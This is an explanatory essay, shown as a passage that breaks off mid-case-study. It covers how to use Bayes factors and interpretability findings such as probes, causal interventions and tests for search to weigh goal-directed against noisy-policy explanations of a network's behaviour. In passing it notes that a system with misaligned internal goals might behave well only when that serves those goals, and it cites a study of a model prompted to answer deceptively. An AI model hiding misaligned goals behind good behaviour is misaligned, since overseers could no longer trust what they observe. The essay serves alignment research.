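# Assigning likelihoods to interpretability findings when comparing goal-directed and noisy-policy explanations of behaviour

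## The two hypotheses and how behaviour alone compares them

There are two common ways to explain the actions of a trained neural network. A goal-directed explanation cites a goal that the actions serve. A noisy-policy explanation cites a fixed rule that turns inputs into actions, with some random error. Often both fit the same behaviour. The difference matters in AI safety because, according to MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, goal-directedness is a critical element of many concerns about harm from AI. An investigator can use Bayes' rule, the formula for revising probabilities given evidence, to compare the two explanations from behaviour. Interpretability research, which studies the computations inside networks, provides another kind of evidence. To combine it with the behavioural evidence, the investigator has to decide how probable each internal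 finding would be under each explanation. There seems to be no established procedure for doing this from start to finish, although the statistical parts are old and well understood.

Suppose a network moves a marker on a grid, one square at a time. The marker enters a narrow corridor moving up, goes up eight squares, meets a wall, turns right, and goes six more squares to a magenta balloon. Three other balloons lie behind its starting square. Two descriptions fit all fourteen moves. In one, the marker takes the shortest route to the magenta balloon. In the other, it keeps going in its current direction until it meets a wall, and then turns right.

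The goal-directed hypothesis, H_G, holds that the system's actions are best described as choices that serve some goal, with occasional errors. The noisy-policy hypothesis, H_N, holds that they are best described by a fixed rule from inputs to actions, plus random error, with no reference to a goal. Suppose the marker bumps into the side wall once on its way up and wastes a move. Under H_G, the bump could be a lapse in pursuing the balloon, and under H_N, a lapse in following the rule. Comparing the hypotheses therefore requires working out how probable the whole record is under each, lapses included. A clumsy record is not in itself evidence for H_N, nor is a flawless one in itself evidence for H_G.

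### Prior odds, likelihoods and the Bayes factor

The probability that a hypothesis gives to an observation is its likelihood. Write D for the recorded behaviour. MacKay (2003), in *Model Comparison and Occam's Razor*, sets out Bayes' rule as a statement about odds, which for these hypotheses reads:

P(H_G | D) / P(H_N | D) = [P(H_G) / P(H_N)] × [P(D | H_G) / P(D | H_N)]

The left side is the posterior odds, the odds after seeing the evidence. The first bracket is the prior odds, the investigator's odds before seeing it. The second bracket is the Bayes factor, which accounts for the behaviour's entire effect on the odds. If a record is 1,000 times as probable under H_G as under H_N, an investigator who began with even odds ends at 1,000 to 1, a probability of 0.999 for H_G. With the same Bayes factor, an investigator who began at 100 to 1 against H_G ends at 10 to 1 in favour, a probability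 of about 0.91.

The likelihood of a long record is a product of many numbers below one, so it quickly becomes tiny. Statisticians therefore work with its logarithm, usually with the sign reversed. A smaller negative log-likelihood means a better prediction. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and a gap of d nats between two hypotheses corresponds to a Bayes factor of e^d, which is about 2.7 for one nat, 150 for five and 22,000 for ten. Kass and Raftery (1995), in *Bayes Factors*, suggest calling a factor of 3 to 20 positive evidence, 20 to 150 strong, and anything above 150 very strong, as a rough description of scientific custom.

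Kass and Raftery also interpret the Bayes factor as a comparison of predictions. Each hypothesis predicts every move from the moves before it, and its score is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities it gave to the moves that occurred. The difference between the two scores is the logarithm of the Bayes factor. This interpretation suits H_G and H_N because both are claims about the best description of a system, and it does not require either to be literally true.

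### The penalty on flexible hypotheses

H_G covers many possible goals and H_N many possible rules, and different goals or rules imply different behaviour. An investigator who has not yet seen the behaviour does not know which one to use, so the likelihood of each hypothesis is the average of its members' likelihoods, weighted by their prior probabilities. Kass and Raftery stress that unknown quantities call for this averaging, which is a different procedure from picking the best-fitting value. Picking the best fit would favour whichever hypothesis had more members to choose from.

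Suppose, with made-up numbers, that H_G contains four equally weighted goals, one of which gives the record a probability of 0.1 while the others give it almost none. Suppose also that H_N contains 10,000 equally weighted rules, one of which gives the record a probability of 1 while the others give it 0. The best rule makes the record ten times more probable than the best goal does. But the average probability of the record is 0.025 under H_G and 0.0001 under H_N, so the Bayes factor is 250 in favour of H_G.

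MacKay uses the sequence −1, 3, 7, 11 as an example. One theory is that each number exceeds the last by a fixed integer. Another is that a cubic formula with fractional coefficients produces each number from the one before. Both can fit the sequence exactly. If the starting number and the fixed step can each be any integer from −50 to 50, the arithmetic theory gives the data a probability of about 1 in 10,000. The cubic theory has three fractional coefficients, each with thousands of possible values, and gives the data a probability of about 2.5 in a trillion. The ratio is roughly forty million to one, before adding any prior preference for simpler theories. MacKay calls the penalty for having many possible settings an Occam factor. In the simplest case, it is one divided by the number of distinct submodels that a hypothesis contained before the data ruled out all but one.

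### The calculation in *Agents and Devices*

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) apply this scheme to the choice between goals and rules. They start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's distinction between explaining a system by its physical workings and explaining it by beliefs and desires. They call a system a device when they describe it directly by its mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent when they describe it by the function it optimises. Devices correspond to H_N and agents to H_G. They build a weighted average, or mixture, over a set of devices and another over a set of agents, and give each mixture a prior probability of one half. The prior odds are therefore 1, so the posterior odds equal the Bayes factor.

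Their test world is a grid with walls and four balloons: red, green, blue and magenta. A device in this world registers only the kind of cell ahead of it (a wall, an empty cell or one of the four balloons) and its own last action. Six kinds of cell and four possible last actions make 24 contexts. A deterministic device assigns one of four actions to each context, so there are 4^24 of them, about 280 trillion. To allow for error, Orseau and colleagues replace the single action in each context with a set of four probabilities, and average over all such sets with equal weight. If the system visits a context n times and takes the four actions n1, n2, n3 and n4 times there, that context contributes the factor

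3! × n1! × n2! × n3! × n4! / (n + 3)!

and the likelihood of the trajectory is the product of these factors over all the contexts visited. The formula rewards repetition. When the same action always follows the same context, the probability of seeing it again climbs from 1/4 on the first visit to 2/5 on the second and 10/13 on the tenth.

The agent mixture contains just four goals, one for each balloon, with a weight of 1/4 apiece. For each goal, Orseau and colleagues work out the best action or actions at every square. They then assume that the agent takes a best action with probability 1 − ε and some other action with probability ε. Nobody knows the error rate ε in advance, so they average over every value from 0 to 1. For a trajectory with a best actions and b other actions, the average is

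∫ (1 − ε)^a ε^b dε = a! × b! / (a + b + 1)!

When several actions are tied for best, the agent splits its probability of choosing a best action evenly among them, and splits its probability of error evenly among the other actions.

All fourteen of the marker's moves in the corridor are best for reaching the magenta balloon, and each square allows only one best move, so the integral gives 1/15. The other three goals fit so badly that they add almost nothing. Multiplying by the weight of 1/4 gives an agent likelihood of 1/60, or 4.09 nats. For the device likelihood, the marker faced an empty square eight times and a wall once while moving up, and an empty square four times and a balloon once while moving right. These contexts contribute 1/165, 1/4, 1/35 and 1/4, which multiply to 1/92,400, or 11.43 nats. The Bayes factor is therefore 1,540 in favour of H_G. Adding one bump into the left-hand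 wall halfway up makes the record 48 times less probable for agents and 32 times less probable for devices, which lowers the Bayes factor only to about 1,030.

Removing the corridor matters far more. Suppose the marker makes the same fourteen moves across an open room, with the balloon in the top row. On each of the first eight moves, going right would have been as good as going up, so the agent mixture gives each option half the probability. Its likelihood falls by a factor of 2^8, or 256. The device likelihood does not change, so the Bayes factor drops to 6. MacDermott and colleagues found a related pattern with their measure of goal-directedness in a small grid world. As they widened the target from one square to four, optimal behaviour scored lower with respect to that target, because more ways of behaving would have done well.

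### Results in the grid world

Orseau and colleagues steered a triangle through their grid and computed the negative log-likelihood of each trajectory under both mixtures. The Bayes factors below follow from the differences.

| Trajectory | Device (nats) | Agent (nats) | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | about 940 for agent |
| Slow route to the blue balloon | 83.53 | 72.04 | about 98,000 for agent |
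| Running in circles, 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | about 290 million for device |
| Following walls | 20.09 | 45.55 | about 110 billion for device |
| Random moves, 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | about 12 for device |

(For the circles and the wall-following, the paper also prints posterior values of 19.40 and 17.24 nats, which do not match its own likelihoods.)

The direct trip to the magenta balloon favours the agent mixture by 6.85 nats. The slow trip to the blue balloon is stronger evidence for a goal, even though it took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. Orseau and colleagues attribute this to the difficulty of reaching the blue balloon, which makes up for the wasted steps. The integral over ε distinguishes inefficiency from lack of a goal.

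The device mixture predicts running in circles well because the triangle keeps returning to the same few contexts. The formula above gives a log loss of 18.08 nats for a loop through four contexts, with six visits to three of them and seven to the other, which is very near the reported figure. The agent mixture predicts the circles worse than uniform random guessing among four actions, which would have a log loss of 34.66 nats over 25 steps.

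The random trajectory shows that a Bayes factor can favour one hypothesis even when both predict poorly. The factor of 12 counts as positive evidence on Kass and Raftery's scale, and with even prior odds it gives the device mixture a probability of 0.92. But both mixtures predicted the trajectory slightly worse than uniform random guessing, which would have a log loss of 138.63 nats over the 100 steps. An investigator should therefore look at the absolute likelihoods as well as their ratio.

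### How the admitted rules and goals decide the result

In another trajectory, the triangle heads for one balloon, turns away before reaching it and goes to another. The device mixture gives this trajectory 64.49 nats, and a mixture of agents that each keep one goal throughout gives it 92.14, which favours devices by a factor of about a trillion. Orseau and colleagues then admitted agents that change goals, with a switching probability that shrinks over the trajectory. This lowered the agent figure to 30.30 nats, which favours agents by a factor of about 700 trillion. The trajectory was the same in both calculations, which differed only in the agents admitted and, to a minor extent, in the handling of ε (fifty sample values replaced an integral).

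The comparison for wall-following also depends on which goals and rules are included. Orseau and colleagues remark that one might be tempted to say of the triangle that "it wants to avoid walls". Their agent mixture includes only the four balloons as goals, so part of its poor score reflects that choice. The list of rules could also be changed. Their devices cannot detect where a distant balloon is. If they could, the table could include the rule "step towards the magenta balloon", which would match every move of the direct trip. But the extra contexts would dilute the device mixture's predictions, so the outcome would depend on how much information about the world each rule could use.

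If any reward function is allowed, the distinction between the two hypotheses disappears. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, studied how to infer what people want from what they do when nobody knows how rational they are. They split a policy into a reward function and a planner, which turns rewards into actions, and proved that any reward function is compatible with any policy under a suitable planner. In one of their degenerate cases, the reward is 1 for doing exactly what the policy does and 0 for anything else, so a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward reproduces the policy. Any fixed rule can therefore be described as pursuing a goal. A general preference for short descriptions does not rule out such cases, because they are among the simplest that fit the behaviour.

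MacDermott and colleagues meet the same difficulty. They measure how much better a model of someone pursuing a goal predicts behaviour than uniform random choice does. A mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8 scores 0.19 nats, and one that always does so scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two moves. If goals may refer to the system's own actions, and the class of goals is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score. They avoid this by defining goals over other variables, such as the states of the world, and mention a penalty on complicated goals as an alternative. A high score is still not a Bayes factor against H_N, because the measure compares goal pursuit with uniform random choice instead of with H_N. A mouse with the fixed rule "go to the side that smells of cheese" would also score 0.69.

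Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude from problems of this sort that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a measurement describes how well a formal model fits a system. They ask whether a mouse wants this piece of cheese, any cheese, or only an end to hunger, and find no general way to tell a goal from a slightly more specific version of it. This is a serious objection to saying without qualification that a system is goal-directed, but it has less force against a Bayes factor stated with its lists of goals and rules and their weights, because anyone can repeat the calculation or change the lists. Orseau and colleagues present their definition as relative to the observer from the start.

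More behaviour helps if it comes from situations where the two explanations predict different actions. *Discovering Agents*, a summary of research at DeepMind, proposes a test of this kind, in which an agent is a system that would behave differently if its actions had different effects. An experimenter could test the marker by moving the magenta balloon to the far end of the corridor, behind the starting square. If the marker still goes up and turns right, the shortest-route description fails, and if it turns round, the wall-following rule fails. But a longer rule that mentions the balloon's position would still fit the behaviour, and no experimenter can try every arrangement of the grid.

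Observing more behaviour would also not reveal the mechanism that produces it. Orseau and colleagues give the example of the policy network in AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program. The network plays at a high level even without tree search. A mechanical description of it is an enormous list of weights, while "it wants to win at the game of go" is short and predicts well. Behaviour can therefore strongly support H_G for a system that merely reacts to the board. In the grid-world experiments, too, a person chose the triangle's moves, and the likelihoods would be the same for any mechanism that produced the same moves. To learn about the mechanism, an investigator has to examine the network itself.

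### Probes and causal interventions

A neural network computes its output in layers, and the numbers each layer produces are called activations. A probe is a small model that researchers train to read a given quantity from those activations. For the marker, they could record activations at many squares and balloon positions, then train a probe to recover the balloon's position. If the probe succeeds on new recordings, the activations contain that information, but the network may not use it. In their survey of the field, *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) therefore recommend following up a probe by intervening on the directions in activation space that it picks out.

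A causal intervention is a change to a network's activations, made to see whether the output changes as predicted. Researchers usually replace a component's activation, and *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists the usual replacements: zeros, the component's average over a dataset, or its value on a different input. Using a value from another input is often the most informative, because researchers can predict a specific new output. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) describes such a test on an image network that counts objects. Transplanting the activations for an additional object into a run on another image changed the network's answer from 1 to 2, but only in the early layers.

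Barez and colleagues list several questions that researchers can test by intervening on a model. Does disabling the component impair the behaviour more than disabling random components of the same size? Does the behaviour persist when researchers overwrite everything else? When they swap activations between inputs, does the output change accordingly? Do unrelated behaviours stay the same? The same survey discusses steering, in which researchers add a chosen direction to the activations to push the output one way. Successful steering shows causal influence but does not by itself reveal the mechanism, since the push may act on several features at once or work through an unintended pathway.

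*Decodability is Not Causality* (Tiwari, Davis and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the features a probe reads can differ from those that drive a model's behaviour. The researchers applied a truthfulness probe to Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a language model they had instructed to answer true-or-false questions deceptively. Using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks activations into many separate features, they ranked features by how closely they aligned with the probe and, separately, by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. Only about 12% of the top features appeared in both rankings. Removing features from both lists flipped between 13% and 27% of the answers, depending on how many were removed. Removing features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and removing random features flipped 1%. When the researchers chose the features on one half of the data and tested on the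 other, the gap between shared and probe-only features narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. A feature that a probe reads is therefore more likely than a random one to drive behaviour, but it may not.

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) examines both behavioural and internal evidence about goal-directedness in GPT-OSS-20B, a language model, as it navigates a grid much like the marker's. For the marker, an investigator might use a probe to find where the network stores the balloon's position, then swap in activations from a run where the balloon lay behind the starting square. If the marker turned round, the stored position would be steering its moves, which would rule out the simple wall-following rule. This result would not yet distinguish a network that compares possible routes from one with a stored response for each position of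 the balloon.

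## Making each hypothesis say something about mechanism

Suppose a further test on the marker's network indicates that the network compares routes before it moves. This result can't yet count as evidence for H_G, because both hypotheses, as defined so far, are claims about actions and give the result no probability. In the calculation by Orseau and colleagues, every agent and every device is a function from past inputs and outputs to probabilities for the next output. The calculation doesn't include activations, so it has no term for a finding about them.

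An investigator also cannot assume that a goal-directed system searches, because the same goal description can fit both a system that searches and one that does not. Orseau and colleagues describe AlphaGo's policy network by its goal, although the network only reacts to the board. The full AlphaGo program adds a tree search, and "it wants to win" describes that program just as well.

A single mechanism can also fit both kinds of description. Orseau and colleagues use Dennett's example of a thermostat, which can be described as a device that starts heating when the temperature falls below the setting, or as an agent that keeps the temperature close to the setting. The two descriptions are about equally simple, and complete knowledge of the wiring would not favour either. The investigator has to add an assumption about how often each kind of system searches before an internal finding can count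 for or against H_G.

### From hypothesis to mechanism to finding

Let the mechanism M be the kind of computation that produces the actions. In the simplest model, M is either search (S) or no search. Search means computation that forms candidate action sequences, evaluates their predicted consequences and uses the result to guide action. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger et al., 2019) gives TreeQN as an example of a network that searches. Its designers built a tree search into how it estimates each action's value.

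Let E be the finding, such as a test's report that a network searches. The hypothesis affects the probability of each mechanism, and the mechanism affects the probability of each test result. The likelihood of the finding is then:

P(E | H) = P(E | S) × P(S | H) + P(E | not S) × P(not S | H)

P(E | S) is the test's sensitivity, the probability of a positive result when search is present. P(E | not S) is its false-positive rate, the probability of a positive result when search is absent. The remaining terms, P(S | H) and P(not S | H), are the probabilities that search is present or absent if the hypothesis is true, and they add up to 1. If the investigator distinguishes more than two mechanisms, the formula has one term for each.

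An investigator could in principle estimate the likelihoods without specifying a mechanism, by collecting networks already known to fit H_G or H_N and counting how often the finding occurs in each group. Xu and Rivera (2024) come close to this in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*. They fine-tuned copies of the language model Llama-2-7B on mathematics problems, training some on only one random token per sequence and others on every token. The one-token training was meant to resemble learning from rare rewards, which Xu and Rivera associate with far-sighted, goal-directed policies. A classifier trained on activations from the two groups could still tell them apart when the models had learned from a different set of problems, and it placed models trained on ten tokens per sequence in between.

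The classifier had evidently learned something general about the training. But the labels recorded how each model was trained, and nobody had shown independently that a goal describes the one-token models better. The experiment therefore helps estimate P(E | type of training) rather than P(E | H_G). Reliable labels for search are easier to get, because researchers can build some networks that search by design, such as TreeQN, and others that don't search. This is the main practical reason for using M to estimate the likelihoods.

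### A worked example

The numbers in this example are made up. Suppose that 60% of goal-directed networks search and 10% of noisy-policy networks do, so P(S | H_G) = 0.6 and P(S | H_N) = 0.1. Suppose also that the test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2. In practice, the first two numbers would come from what is known about the architecture, training and scale, and the other two from trials on networks whose mechanism is known. If the test reports search, the likelihoods are:

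P(E | H_G) = 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.56

P(E | H_N) = 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.26

The Bayes factor is 0.56/0.26, or 2.15 in favour of H_G. With even prior odds, the probability of H_G rises from 0.50 to 0.68. This is weak evidence, below the factor of 3 at which Kass and Raftery start to call evidence positive.

Counting imaginary networks makes it easier to see why. The table follows 1,000 of them, half under each hypothesis.

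| Kind of network | Number | Test reports search | Test reports no search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal-directed, searches | 300 | 240 | 60 |
| Goal-directed, does not search | 200 | 40 | 160 |
| Noisy policy, searches | 50 | 40 | 10 |
| Noisy policy, does not search | 450 | 90 | 360 |

Search is rare under H_N, so most of the test's positive results for search in noisy-policy networks are false (90 of 130). These false positives weaken the evidence that a positive result provides.

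If the test detects no search, the likelihoods are 1 − 0.56 = 0.44 and 1 − 0.26 = 0.74. The Bayes factor is 0.44/0.74, or about 0.59, which lowers the probability of H_G from 0.50 to 0.37. An investigator who would count a positive result for H_G must therefore count a null result against it, though the null result is slightly weaker evidence.

The formula assumes that the finding and the hypothesis are conditionally independent given the mechanism. In other words, once we know whether a network searches, the test result has the same probability under H_G and H_N. This assumption could fail because networks that pursue a goal without searching may store the goal's position, which might produce a false positive on a test for search. If the false-positive rate were 0.3 for goal-directed networks and still 0.2 for the others, P(E | H_G) would be 0.60 and the Bayes factor 2.31. The investigator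 could fix this by treating "stores the goal but does not search" as a third mechanism with its own error rate.

### Two ceilings on the Bayes factor

Two ratios limit how strongly a report of search can favour H_G. One is P(S | H_G)/P(S | H_N), which is 6 in the example. Correct reports of search come from 240 goal-directed and 40 noisy-policy networks, a ratio of 6. False reports come from 40 and 90, a ratio of 0.44. The ratio for all reports combined must lie between these two. A perfect test would make no false reports and would detect every searching network, 300 goal-directed and 50 noisy-policy, giving a Bayes factor of exactly 6. No test could do better, because the finding bears on the hypotheses only through whether the network searches.

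The Bayes factor also can't exceed the sensitivity divided by the false-positive rate, here 0.8/0.2 = 4. Each likelihood is a weighted average of 0.8 and 0.2, so neither can be higher than 0.8 or lower than 0.2. The Bayes factor would reach 4 only if every goal-directed network searched and no noisy-policy network did.

The actual Bayes factor of 2.15 is well below both, because neither hypothesis settles whether search is present and the test makes errors. Reducing false positives helps more than catching every case of search. Halving the false-positive rate to 0.1 raises the Bayes factor to 3.06, while raising the sensitivity to 1 brings it only to 2.43. Better tests alone cannot raise it above 6. Even with a perfect test, P(S | H_N) would have to be 0.03 or less to reach the factor of 20 that Kass and Raftery call strong evidence.

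The same reasoning sets a lower limit on the Bayes factor for a null result. It cannot fall below P(not S | H_G)/P(not S | H_N), which is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44, in the first case and 0.2/0.8, or 0.25, in the second. In the first case, even a perfect test that found no search would leave H_G with a probability of 0.31, starting from even odds, because 40% of goal-directed networks do not search.

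### Goals without search, and search without a stable goal

A goal-directed network that does not search is easy to construct. On an open ten-by-ten grid, the marker can be on any of 100 squares and the balloon on any of the other 99, which makes 9,900 combinations. A network could store a table with the best move for each. It would send the marker to the balloon by a shortest route every time, even after an experimenter moved the balloon, but it would only be looking up answers. Any search would have happened earlier, when someone or some training process filled in the table. Hubinger and colleagues make a similar distinction with a bottle cap, which does no searching itself but keeps water in a bottle because a person searched for a design that would.

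Tables become impractical as the number of situations grows. If each of the other 98 squares can be open or walled, there are about 3 × 10^29 wall layouts for every pair of positions. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) argues more generally that adding a little to what a system can do tends to multiply its internal complexity, so a brain that copes with open-ended situations must represent them in some compact and extendable way. This is a reason to raise P(S | H_G) when a network pursues its goal across many unfamiliar layouts. But it does not establish that the network uses search, because a few rules of thumb might also be enough, such as stepping towards the balloon and following any wall in the way.

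Rajcic and Søgaard likewise argue that one goal can have many implementations, even within a single system. They cite work by El-Gaby and colleagues, who found that brain activity in mice tracked the animal's progress through the steps of a task. They interpret this as showing that the mice did not need to represent the goal explicitly to reach it. They also trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups, and used a classifier to predict from the weights which task each network had learned. The classifier did no better than chance, which is a reason to be cautious about inferring a particular goal from a network's weights. The result is less relevant to detecting search, because the classifier had to identify the task rather than the kind of computation, and the tasks involved no sequences of actions to search through.

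Search can also occur in a system that a fixed rule describes best. The marker's wall-following rule could come from a network that predicts whether its next step would hit a wall, considers the alternatives and picks the one to its right. This network searches, but "keep going until you meet a wall, then turn right" describes all of its behaviour. Another network might search carefully for the best route but choose a new target at random before every move. If the targets lie equally often in all four directions, the marker's moves will look random. Orseau and colleagues can accommodate an agent that changes its goal, but only if it does so rarely.

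Hubinger and colleagues assume that search gives a system enough structure for researchers to expect coherent objectives. In a footnote, they call this assumption reasonable but say it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient for coherent objectives. Until someone settles this, P(S | H_G) should stay below 1 and P(S | H_N) above 0, at least where the two hypotheses concern only the best description of behaviour.

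### Whether pursuing a goal requires search

Some researchers would object to that last condition because they think that pursuing a goal partly consists in having the right mechanism. Philosophers disagree in a similar way about belief. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Belief* (2006), some consider internal representations essential to having beliefs, while others consider internal structure incidental. The entry gives the example of Rudolfo, an alien who settles in the United States and becomes a tax lawyer and football fan. Even if nobody knows what is inside his head, it seems natural to say he believes a field goal is worth three points.

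In Dennett's view, a system has beliefs and desires if treating it as a rational agent reliably predicts much of its behaviour. Researchers first find that this way of predicting works and then interpret some of the internal states as representations, rather than finding representations first and concluding from them that the system has beliefs. Dennett says there are many ways to order 500 shares of General Motors, just as there are many ways to design a spark plug. Martians who could predict every movement of a stockbroker's fingers would still miss something real, he argues, if they did not notice that very different movements would have had the same effect on the market.

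One worry is that this makes goals too easy to attribute. One could say that a lectern wants to stay at the centre of the civilised world and believes it is already there. Dennett replies that this doesn't help us predict anything, since we already knew the lectern would stay put. He also argues that although an observer is free to try describing a system by its beliefs and desires, whether the description succeeds is an objective fact.

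Hubinger and colleagues, by contrast, call a system an optimizer if it searches through possible outputs, plans or similar options for those that score well on an objective represented inside it. They write that this depends on the system's internal structure, not its input-output behaviour. They also describe optimising for something as pursuing a goal. Their definition is stricter than S because it requires an explicit objective as well as a search. On the podcast AXRP (2021), Hubinger mentioned Dennett's approach as one alternative, then called his own definition "very mechanistic". *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Goal-Directedness* makes the distinction slightly differently and focuses on how an agent represents and uses its goal.

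The best argument for looking at mechanism is that past behaviour may not show what a system will do in new situations. Hubinger and colleagues imagine a network trained to reach the doors in a series of mazes, where every door is red. In a maze with blue doors and some red objects, the network might go to the doors or to the objects, and its behaviour in training fits both goals equally well. If the network searches, knowing the objective that guides the search should let us predict which it will choose. Mechanism also matters for safety because, as *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* points out, a system with misaligned internal goals might behave well whenever that served those goals.

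A search mechanism does not guarantee good predictions either. A network that searches using a faulty model of the maze may fail to reach anything, while a reactive network trained on enough mazes may keep finding the door. Dennett's approach covers both networks, but the mechanistic approach explains why a prediction should hold in situations not yet observed.

*Discovering Agents* takes an intermediate position. Its test requires a system to adapt if the effects of its actions change, but does not require it to search. A network with an accurate model of the grid could adapt by searching again. A reactive network might have learned suitable responses to the change in advance, or might adapt only after more training.

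### What each view implies for the Bayes factor

If H_G is a claim about behaviour, as it is here and for Dennett, P(S | H_G) and P(S | H_N) are empirical quantities. Search can then be evidence for H_G without being part of what H_G means. Xu and Rivera, for example, define goal-directedness without assuming anything about internal structure, but they expect that a goal-directed policy will probably need some internal way of choosing actions by their consequences.

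Search may also be equally probable under both hypotheses. In a grid so simple that hardly any network needs to search, that probability might be 0.1. The finding would then have a probability of 0.26 under each hypothesis, and the Bayes factor would be 1. A perfect test would also give a Bayes factor of 1, since it would detect search with a probability of 0.1 under each. Search could even be more common under H_N, in which case finding it would count against H_G.

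The Bayes factor also moves towards 1 if goals are defined so permissively that any fixed rule counts as pursuing one. *Formalising the intentional stance 1* (2024) proves that a system is uniquely optimal for some combination of goal and environment if and only if it is deterministic. If H_G admits all such goals, it covers every deterministic network, whether or not the network searches, and gives no basis for expecting one mechanism over another.

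On Dennett's view, the Bayes factor for an internal finding would also be 1 if an investigator already knew how the network would act in every possible situation, because the behaviour alone would determine its best description. A finding of search matters on this view only because nobody has observed everything the network would do.

On a strict mechanistic view, P(S | H_G) is 1 by definition, but the rest of the calculation must change too. The 200 imaginary networks that pursue a goal without searching no longer belong under H_G, so its prior probability falls from 0.50 to 0.30. The rival hypothesis now covers the other 700 networks, of which 170 test positive. The Bayes factor for a report of search is therefore 0.8/(170/700), or 3.29, compared with 2.15 on the behavioural view. The final probability is nevertheless lower. Of the 410 networks that test positive, 240 (59%) are goal-directed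 in the strict sense, compared with 68% in the behavioural sense. After a null result, the probability is 10% in the strict sense and 37% in the behavioural sense.

Both calculations use the same test results and the same 1,000 networks. Their answers differ only because the two sides disagree about whether networks that pursue a goal without searching count as goal-directed. An investigator can therefore calculate a probability for each of the four kinds of network in the table and let readers add up the probabilities of the kinds that meet their own definition.

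## Deciding in advance what counts as a finding of search

The worked example treated the finding as a test with two outcomes, search or no search. Real experiments produce probe accuracies and changes in output, so researchers should decide before they run the test which of these results count as a finding of search. If they choose the definition after seeing the data, the test's original error rates no longer apply.

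Suppose an investigator has five definitions of search, runs a test for each, and reports search if any test is positive. Each test has a sensitivity of 0.8 and a false-positive rate of 0.2, as before, and their errors are independent. A network that searches will almost certainly pass at least one test, but a network that does not search will also do so with probability 1 − 0.8^5, or 0.67. If goal-directed and noisy-policy networks search as often as in the worked example, the Bayes factor for "at least one positive" is 1.23, compared with 2.15 for a single test chosen beforehand. An investigator who published only one positive test, with its usual error rates, would wrongly claim a Bayes factor of 2.15. Publishing all five results would solve the problem, because E would then be the whole pattern of positives and negatives, which has its own probability under each mechanism.

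### A ladder of outcomes

Researchers have used words such as "planning", "look-ahead" and "search" for results of very different strength, so it helps to rank the possible results from weakest to strongest. The table applies this ranking to the marker's network and gives one way each result could arise without search.

| Result | Example in the marker's network | How it could arise without search |
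|---|---|---|
| Future actions are decodable | A probe at the start of the corridor reads the coming right turn | A fixed rule makes the turn predictable |
| They causally affect output | Overwriting the stored turn sends the marker left | The network retrieves a stored route |
| The network evaluates alternatives | Activations for two routes rise and fall as obstacles appear | Learned habits of different strength compete |
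| The evaluation selects the action | Raising one route's score makes the marker take it | The scores come from training, without any prediction of where a route leads |

Decoding is the weakest result because it requires only that the future be predictable. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) gives the example of a model that outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could probably read many future numbers from its activations, but the task requires no planning. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) studies where language models store a coming rhyme. It explains that if a model attends strongly to the rhyme word when it processes the line break, a probe could pick up information about the rhyme from the activations there, even if no later computation uses it.

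If changing a representation changes a model's behaviour, the model uses that information, but it may still be following a stored route rather than searching. Hanna and Ameisen also doubt that an effect on a later word is enough to count as planning. A model that reads "The capital of Texas" may already represent Austin, and removing that representation may stop it from naming Austin later. But the next word, "is", probably doesn't depend on that representation. They therefore count a representation as planning only if it also affects the words leading up to the planned one.

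Evidence that a network weighs alternatives is stronger, but a purely reactive network can also score every move. It might have learned in training that right turns succeed more often than left turns in corridors like this one. It would then make the move with the highest score without predicting where either turn leads. The upper two results therefore indicate search only if the network scores sequences of actions by their predicted consequences. If those scores also determine which action it takes, the finding matches the definition of S.

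An investigator can let E be the highest result the network reaches. The next table gives made-up probabilities for the case where the investigator runs all four tests.

| Highest result reached | Probability with search | Probability without search | Bayes factor for H_G |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Decodable | 0.15 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Causal effect | 0.30 | 0.20 | 1.24 |
| Alternatives evaluated | 0.20 | 0.04 | 2.43 |
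| Evaluation selects the action | 0.30 | 0.01 | 4.72 |

Here, finding that a network's future actions are decodable but have no causal effect is evidence against H_G, because a searching network would usually have passed the next test too. If the researchers had run only the probe, they could have concluded only that the result was "decodable or higher". That outcome has a probability of 0.95 with search and 0.60 without, so the Bayes factor is 1.58 in favour of H_G. The investigator therefore needs to know which tests the researchers ran as well as which succeeded.

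### A Sokoban-playing agent

In the puzzle game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto targets but cannot pull them, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a network that plays Sokoban on an eight-by-eight grid with four boxes. The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM, or DRC, a design with no explicit model of its environment and no built-in search. It runs through its three layers three times, in three "ticks", before each move. After training, it solved 97.3% of new levels. It also solved more of the harder levels when the researchers made it wait before its first move. Planning during the wait could explain this improvement, but so could learned rules of thumb, so the researchers also examined the network's internal workings.

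"Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning" counts a Sokoban-playing agent as planning only if it forms plans, evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and acts under their influence. The researchers also specified two concepts they expected a plan to consist of. For each square, one records the direction from which the agent will next step onto it, and the other records the direction in which the agent will next push a box off it. Either can also take the value "never".

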